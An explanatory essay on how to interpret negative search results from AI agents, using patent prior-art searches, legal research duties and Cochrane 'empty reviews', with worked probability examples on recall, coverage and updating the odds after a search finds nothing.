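Their conclusion is less secure than the totals suggest. The savings consist of $491 million in court costs, $112 million in patent office reviews and $301 million in applicants' legal fees. The saving in legal fees assumes that better first examinations lead to fewer rounds of argument. Without it, the savings fall to $603 million and no longer cover the cost. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, questions whether more time would really reduce the number of rounds and whether the office could hire enough good examiners. But the calculation also leaves out the harm that invalid patents do by raising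 prices and keeping competitors away, and including it would strengthen the case for searching longer.

Another reply to Lemley is that the companies he relies on to challenge bad patents may each gain too little from doing so. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, who see a "grave imbalance of incentives" between a patent's owner and a potential challenger. The owner keeps the whole benefit of a patent that survives, while a company that gets it cancelled pays the full legal bill but frees its competitors as well. Many bad patents may therefore survive.

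In IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the patent attorney Gene Quinn defends the patent office on grounds of cost. He says that applicants spend $10,000 to $20,000 on a patent while challengers may spend over $1 million to defeat one, so nobody should expect the first search to be perfect. He is right, but how much searching is enough remains an open question.

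### When another search is worth its cost

Underneath Lemley's argument is a simple rule, which applies to an agent's search as well as an examiner's: keep searching while the expected loss that the next search would prevent is greater than its cost. Let *q* be the chance that a relevant item exists after the searches so far, *d* the chance that the next search would find it, *L* the loss that finding it now would prevent, and *C* the cost of the search. Another search is worthwhile if

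*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the inventor will lose $300,000 if he builds a business on a patent that someone later cancels. The agent has found nothing, but there is still an 8% chance that damaging prior art exists. A professional search costs $6,000 and has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. The expected saving is 0.08 × 0.5 × $300,000 = $12,000, which is more than the search costs, so he should pay for it.

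If the professional also finds nothing, the chance that prior art exists falls to about 4.2%. A third search, of trade catalogues, would cost another $6,000 and have perhaps a 30% chance of finding any prior art that exists. He should stop, because the search would save him an expected $3,750, less than it costs. It would be worth doing if he stood to lose $3 million, since the expected saving would then be $37,500.

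Under the rule, he stops looking while there is still a 4% chance that prior art exists, so his lawyer should not claim that none exists. The answer also depends on *d*, which may be close to zero if the professional searches the same database with the same words as the agent.

*L* should include other people's losses too. If the pharmacist's hospital saves an hour of her time by skipping a search, but a patient suffers kidney damage that a published case report would have prevented, a calculation that counts only the hospital's losses will underestimate *L*.

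### Contrary cases and the lawyer's opponent

A law firm looking for contrary decisions can usually start from favourable ones. A citator, such as Shepard's or KeyCite, lists the later decisions that cite a given case and flags those that overrule, criticise or distinguish it. Like other citation tracing, it can find decisions whose wording the firm didn't think to search for, but it misses those that cite none of the firm's starting cases. A state court that refused to enforce the clause under a consumer protection statute, for example, might cite none of them. The flags depend on editors or software reading each decision correctly, so an unflagged case may still have lost its authority.

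Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly fail to disclose a legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client's position, if the opposing lawyer hasn't disclosed it. For a state-law question before a California court, this could cover a California Supreme Court decision but not one from Ohio. The rule covers only authorities the lawyer knows about. If the firm's agent missed the California decision, the firm would not have broken this rule by staying silent, although it might have failed in its separate duty to research competently.

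Lemley notes that patent applicants similarly must disclose relevant prior art they know of but have no duty to search for it, and that most don't search, partly because anything they found could make the patent harder to get. A duty to disclose what one knows can therefore discourage looking. It protects a court or patent office from concealment, but not from missing an item that nobody has found.

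The opposing lawyer provides that second protection, because their side gains directly from finding the contrary decision. The judge and the judge's clerks may look for it too, so a court can act on a brief that cites only one side's cases. The law firm's client is less well protected, because the decision may surface only at the hearing, after the client has turned down a good settlement.

### When nobody challenges the result

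An opponent's failure to produce anything is evidence only if the opponent searched. Suppose there is a 30% chance that damaging prior art exists for a patent, but only 2% of patents are ever challenged. Even if challengers always found such prior art when it existed, the lack of any produced so far would lower the chance only to 29.6%. If a competitor were known to have searched, with an 80% chance of finding any that existed, its failure to produce any would lower the chance to about 8%.

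Many private decisions have no opponent to rebut the presumption. If the pharmacist accepts "there are no studies" and approves the two drugs, no competitor would gain from finding the study she missed. The patient is unlikely to look for it, and a doctor who sees the patient's kidneys fail may blame the underlying disease. The pharmacist could ask a colleague to try to prove the report wrong, but the colleague would need enough time and a different search strategy to do more than approve the agent's work.

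In legal ethics, Model Rule 3.3 requires a lawyer who appears before a judge without an opponent to disclose all material facts that he or she knows, including harmful ones, because nobody else is there to challenge the lawyer's account. An agent that reports to a user who won't check its findings could similarly volunteer the weaknesses of its search, such as sources it couldn't open and close matches it rejected.

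A challenge can also come too late to undo the harm, and an early search is worth more in those cases. According to the USPTO, the judges decided the 2021 cases an average of about 12 years after the original examination. In that time, competitors may have paid royalties or abandoned a product because of a patent the office should not have granted. The harm can be especially great with secondary drug patents, which cover things like a new formulation of an existing medicine. In a paper on these patents, Frakes and Wasserman find that the benefits of closer examination, including lower drug prices, greatly outweigh its costs.

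Sometimes a later challenge isn't available either. Yelderman cites a survey of practitioners that put the cost of taking an inter partes review to a final decision at about $324,000, which rules it out for most small companies. The USPTO can also refuse to hear a challenge. In *Dabico v. AXA Power* (June 2025, designated informative in January 2026), it declined a review because of the patent owner's "settled expectations" and because the challenger had not persuaded it that the review was a good use of its resources. Such refusals give owners more certainty but weaken the argument that the office can leave thorough searching to challengers.

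### AI tools on both sides

The safeguard also depends on the challenger missing different things from the first searcher. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an old hinge patent exists, and the inventor's agent and a competitor's agent each have a 50% chance of finding it if it does. If neither finds it and their misses are independent, the chance that it exists falls to about 10%. If they share a search service, as the agents in PatentAgentBench did, and make the same mistakes, the chance falls only to about 18%.

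Patent offices now use AI search themselves. The USPTO has added More Like This Document and Similarity Search to its examiners' system, which covers about 100 million US and foreign patents. In October 2025 it opened a pilot in which applicants could pay for an automated AI search before examination and receive a ranked list of up to ten documents. The EPO made AI the theme of its 2026 Search and Examination Matters conference, as Best reports in *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?*. The current EPO Guidelines, in force since 1 April 2026, include the office's first formal guidance on AI, according to Murgitroyd's *EPO guidelines for examination*.

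A ranked search returns a full list even when nothing in it is relevant, so someone still has to judge whether the closest document is close enough to suggest that the search covered the right area.

The USPTO's study of missed documents shows how an office could test such tools. Each of the 133 documents helped defeat a patent after the original examination missed it, so they are a harder and more useful test than documents examiners routinely cite. The reviewers could use the new AI tools in their fresh searches, but the study doesn't report how much the tools contributed. Rerunning the original examiners' search strategies with current tools found only 14% of the documents, which suggests that a better system alone doesn't help much.

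A challenger who expects that the examiner used a good AI patent search may do better to look outside the patent collections. About 17% of the cancellations that Yelderman studied cited at least one type of publication that an ordinary prior art search would be unlikely to find, such as a product brochure, a trade catalogue or a paper handed out at a conference. The Korean catalogue that showed the inventor's hinge ten years ago would be one of these. If neither side's index contains it, only someone who remembers the product is likely to produce it.

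## What can be inferred when a search finds nothing at all

The six views differ most when a search finds nothing. Someone who trusts the agent then answers "no", while someone who insists on full coverage answers "unknown". Someone who wants a probability will have trouble estimating one, because most methods of measuring recall need relevant items, and a negative report contains none. When a search does find relevant items, the views mostly lead to compatible advice, since anyone can use those items to judge how well the search works.

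### Formulas with nothing to count

Suppose two people search separately for prior art on the inventor's hinge, and neither finds any. The standard formulas then give these results:

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total, by basic capture-recapture | *n*₁*n*₂/*m* | 0/0, undefined |
| Total, by Chapman's correction | (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1 | 0 |
| Number missed, by Chao's formula | *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) | 0/0, undefined |
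| Relative recall | seeds found/seeds known | 0/0, undefined |
| True recall | items found/items that exist | 0 if anything exists, otherwise undefined |

Chapman's estimate of zero is the most misleading result because it looks like an answer. The variance formula also gives zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the two searches had proved that no prior art exists. Two queries with a filter that nothing could match would produce the same numbers. If the searches had instead found 30 and 24 documents with none in common, Chapman's correction would estimate the total at 31 × 25 − 1 = 774.

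Capture-recapture fails when both searches find nothing, because it uses the same finds to estimate both how many items exist and how good the searches are. Both searches are certain to come back empty if no prior art exists, but also if 50 documents exist and neither search can find any of them. The result fits both explanations equally well, and the estimate of zero arises only because the formula adds one and then subtracts it.

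A random sample of the documents that a search left out can also contain nothing relevant, even when the search missed many relevant documents. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample can give a false impression of perfect recall in this way. In one of his examples, a search returned 1,000 relevant documents and left out 100,000 documents, of which 3,000 were relevant, so its true recall was 25%. If a reviewer reads a random 100 of the documents left out, there is about a 5% chance that none is relevant, and the estimated recall is then 100%. If the reviewer reads only 20, the chance is 54%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to read fewer documents.

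Even a large sample is little help when the answer depends on one document, such as a single leaked email. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of finding that document has to read 95% of the collection.

### Substitute questions with known answers

The inventor needs the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would find a relevant document if one existed. He can estimate it by testing the search on a similar question whose relevant documents are already known. The estimate applies to his own question only if the unknown document would be about as easy to find as the known ones.

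The simplest substitute is a broader version of the question. The pharmacist did this when she used studies of drug A to judge a search for drugs A and B together. The inventor could test how well the agent finds patents on folding-screen hinges of any design. A broader question has more known items to test with, which gives a tighter bound on recall, but those items resemble the target less. If the agent finds 59 of 59 ordinary hinge patents, its recall for such patents is very likely above 95%. Its recall may be lower for a patent on a folding music stand that uses the same mechanism.

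A search that finds nothing can be tested on near misses, which closely resemble the document being sought. The inventor's claim combines plates, gears and a spring, and many patents may show two of these features even if none shows all three. The agent should list every document with at least two of the features, because a query that requires all three would correctly exclude the near misses and so could not be tested on them. The test set also needs every pairing of features. If all the test patents show plates and gears, the test can't reveal that the agent misses springs described as "detents" or "biasing members".

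This test assumes that the third feature doesn't change where a document appears or how it describes the mechanism, which may be wrong. A document with all three features could be easier to find because it has more words for a query to match, or harder to find if the combination is typical of another field, such as medical equipment, with its own vocabulary.

Another option is to test the agent on an old question whose answer surfaced later. The agent receives a patent claim that a challenger eventually defeated, and may use only sources from before the challenge. It succeeds if it finds the decisive document, which the original examiner missed. Such documents are harder to find than most seeds, which makes them more like the one the inventor is worried about. The USPTO's reviewers did something similar when they searched afresh for 133 documents that examiners had missed and found 53% of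 them. If the inventor's search had that detection probability and he started with a 30% chance that prior art exists, a negative report would lower that chance to about 17%.

The cut-off date is essential because later sources may contain the answer. An agent that researches Erdős problem 333 today can read online that Erdős settled it in 1977. Restricting the sources doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the tester should prefer answers that were found after the model's training data ends. The replay also assumes that documents found late resemble documents that nobody has found yet, which may be even harder to find.

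Of these substitutes, only planted documents can have all three features. The inventor can't add a fake patent to a public database, but he could copy a few thousand real patents into a private index and mix in ten fake ones. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's queries should write the fake patents, in the styles of different decades and industries. The test shows whether the agent finds and recognises the full combination when a document describes it in unfamiliar words. The test is valid only if the fake patents are as hard to find as real ones, and it can't detect gaps in the public database.

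### Three features of a hinge

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent reports that no single document shows all three features of an invention. Before the search, the inventor's patent attorney had collected 20 patents that each show exactly two of the features, checked that the databases contained them, and withheld the list from the agent. According to the search log, the agent retrieved 17 of the 20, or 85%.

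The method used earlier for seeds gives a one-tailed 95% lower bound of about 66% on the agent's recall. This bound allows only for the possibility that recall is too low. A two-tailed interval, the kind Webber studies, also has an upper limit, and its lower limit here is about 62%. The one-tailed bound suits the attorney's purpose, but he should say which he used.

Suppose the attorney puts the chance that such a document exists at 30% before the search, and treats recall on the 20 patents as the detection probability. The chance that remains after the negative report is

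0.3 × 0.15/(0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7) ≈ 6%

at the estimate of 85%, and

0.3 × 0.34/(0.3 × 0.34 + 0.7) ≈ 13%

at the lower bound. The 13% is deliberately cautious. Someone who considered every level of recall equally likely before the test would now expect it to be 18/22, or about 82%, and would put the remaining chance at 7%. The attorney may still prefer the cautious figure because the 20 patents are only a substitute for the document he is worried about.

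Both figures are based on the assumption that the document, if it exists, is in the databases the agent searched. If only 90% of such documents are there, the detection probability at the lower bound falls to 0.9 × 0.66, or about 59%, and the remaining chance that the document exists rises to about 15%.

The attorney could estimate coverage by collecting known documents from elsewhere and looking them up. *Validation of the global resource of eczema trials (GREAT database)* reports such a check, in which 13 of 88 known trials (15%) were not found in a database. Of those 13, one did not meet the database's criteria, five had too little information for a reliable match, and two were listed under a different citation, so only five (6%) were truly missing. Coverage was therefore 85% or 94%, depending on whether all 13 or only those five count as missing. For the hinge, those figures would give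 a remaining chance of 16% or 14%, so the attorney needn't settle which count to use.

He should look more closely at the three patents that the agent missed:

| Features shown | Patents withheld | Patents retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plates and gears | 7 | 7 |
| Plates and spring | 7 | 5 |
| Gears and spring | 6 | 5 |

All three missed patents have a spring, as would any document that defeats the claim on its own. For the 13 patents with a spring, recall is 77% and the lower bound is only about 51%. It could easily be chance that all three misses have a spring, but if they all use a word that the agent didn't search for, the attorney should have the agent search again with that word. He would then need new patents to test the revised search.

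The next table starts from the 15% result and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that the document exists |
|---|---|
| 30% before the search, 66% recall, 90% coverage | 15% |
| 10% before the search | 4% |
| 50% before the search | 29% |
| 85% recall | 9% |
| 51% recall | 19% |
| 100% coverage | 13% |
| 50% coverage | 22% |

The starting probability matters most, and the search can't supply it. The odds after a negative report are the odds before it multiplied by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the detection probability. This factor is about 0.41 in the base case. Across the table's other recall and coverage figures, it varies less than threefold, but the starting odds at 50% are nine times those at 10%. The attorney could base his starting probability on how often examiners have cited a single decisive document against similar hinge claims.

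The most important assumption about the search is that a document with all three features is as easy to find as one with two. If the agent would never find such a document, for example because it belongs to a field the agent didn't consider, the chance that one exists stays at 30% whatever the test score. Coverage also limits how much a better query can help. With 90% coverage, even a search that found everything in its databases would leave a 4% chance that the document exists elsewhere.

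An attorney who signed "no prior art exists" would be claiming more than he knows. He could sign something like this:

An AI agent searched the patent databases listed in the attached record on 1 October 2026 for a single document showing a hinge with two plates, gears that turn them together and a spring that holds the screen half open. It found none. In a test, it retrieved 17 of 20 withheld patents that show two of these features, which gives a 95% lower bound on recall of 66%. If a document with all three features is as easy to find as these, and if 90% of such documents are in these databases, the odds that one exists fall to about two-fifths of what they were before the search. The agent did not search trade catalogues and could not search unpublished patent applications.

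The statement gives the change in the odds instead of a final probability, so a cautious investor who starts at 50% and an optimistic inventor who starts at 10% can both use it. It covers only the possibility that a single document defeats the claim on its own. Two of the 17 near-miss patents that the agent retrieved for the test might together defeat the claim by making the invention obvious, so the attorney should read them for that reason too.

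### Reviews that found no eligible study

Systematic reviewers sometimes publish an "empty review", which is a review that found no study meeting its criteria. The searches behind these reviews are careful, and later versions sometimes show whether eligible studies were found afterward. *Empty reviews in Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews* (Jamtvedt, Johansen and colleagues) counted empty reviews in early 2007. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) did the same for August 2010, and *Empty review evaluation* (Jones, 2022) covered new and updated reviews from the following 11 years.

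| Count | Reviews | Empty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamtvedt and colleagues, early 2007 | 3,009 | 214 | 7.1% |
| Yaffe and colleagues, August 2010 | 4,320 | 376 | 8.7% |
| Jones, August 2010 to August 2021 | 6,488 | 495 | 7.6% |

Jamtvedt and colleagues report that 14% of reviews were empty, but their own counts come to 7.1%. The share varied widely by subject. In 2010 it was 27% for cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders, while some groups of reviewers had no empty reviews.

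Medical questions without studies are probably more common than these percentages from published reviews suggest, so the pharmacist should not use them to estimate how often a question has no studies. Kew and Welsh report in *A new approach to 'empty' reviews* that Cochrane encourages its groups to favour reviews likely to include studies. They planned to count the important questions their group had turned down because nobody expected any trials.

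An empty review also doesn't mean nobody has studied the subject. Yaffe and colleagues suggest that some reviews are empty because the field is new or the question is very narrow, and many because their criteria for study design are very strict. The empty reviews in their count listed an average of 9.6 excluded studies, and one listed 124. If a review accepted only randomised trials, the pharmacist might find the case report she needs among its exclusions. Jones suggests that empty reviews became slightly less common partly because more reviews now accept other kinds of study.

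Reviewers disagree about how much to say about excluded studies. Yaffe and colleagues describe an exchange that began in 2007, when Lang and colleagues proposed that empty reviews should include observations from ineligible studies. Green and colleagues replied that conclusions drawn from such studies could be biased and mislead readers. Both have a point, and an agent can satisfy both by listing the studies that nearly qualified and its reasons for rejecting them, without drawing conclusions about the treatment.

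Such a list also helps the reader judge the search. In the 2010 count, 88 of the 376 empty reviews (23%) listed no excluded, ongoing or unassessed studies. Readers of these reviews can't tell from the lists whether the search found anything close to the subject. Some of the searches may have found unlisted near misses, since Jones noticed that some later reviews mentioned excluded studies only in the main text.

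Nobody appears to have measured how often empty reviews were wrong when they came out. Jamtvedt and colleagues traced 31 reviews that had been empty in an earlier version and found that 10 were still empty in 2007. The other 21 had presumably gained at least one study, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of empty reviews were wrong. The studies may have appeared after the first search, or the reviewers may have relaxed their criteria. Reviewers may also have been quicker to update a review when they knew of a new study. The researchers said they couldn't trace a valid history because the versions were poorly linked.

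Comparing a study's date and design with the original search shows whether the search missed the study or the study is new. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* reports this comparison for an updated review that had found studies the first time. The update added four studies to the original 16, and two of the four should have been in the original. One had been lost when a single author selected the studies, and the other turned up in the reference list of a newly found study. The original had therefore found at most 16 of 18 eligible studies. If either missed study had been the only one on its subject, the same mistake would have produced a review that wrongly reported no studies.

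Reviewers' expectations that little new research will appear may be fairly reliable. Bastian and Hemkens (2019), in *Enough evidence and other endings*, followed 180 Cochrane reviews that their authors had marked "stable" by 2013, meaning they had stopped updating them but expected them to stay current. By 2019, 16 had returned to normal status and Cochrane had withdrawn another five. Five of the 16 had gained new studies, which changed the conclusions of two. But the 180 were not chosen for containing no studies, and because reviewers no longer updated them routinely, new studies may have gone unnoticed.

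A true negative report can also become false with time. *Interventions for patent ductus arteriosus (PDA) in preterm infants*, an overview from 2023, includes an empty review on fluid restriction in very small babies whose search ended in December 2010. The review may still be right, but its search can't show whether anyone ran a trial in the following 12 years. Suppose the pharmacist relies on a search of the same age that left a 4% chance that a study existed, and that each year brings a 2% chance of a first study. The chance that one exists now is

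1 − 0.96 × 0.98¹² ≈ 25%

Ongoing studies can be an early sign of this. About 10% of empty reviews listed at least one ongoing study in the 2010 count, and about 22% did in the later count by Jones. If the pharmacist's search had found a registered trial of her two drugs, she could look for its results after the planned completion date.

For the inventor, though, documents published after his filing date generally don't count as prior art. The main exception is patent applications that were still secret when he filed, so he should have the agent repeat the search about 18 months after filing, when most of them will be public.
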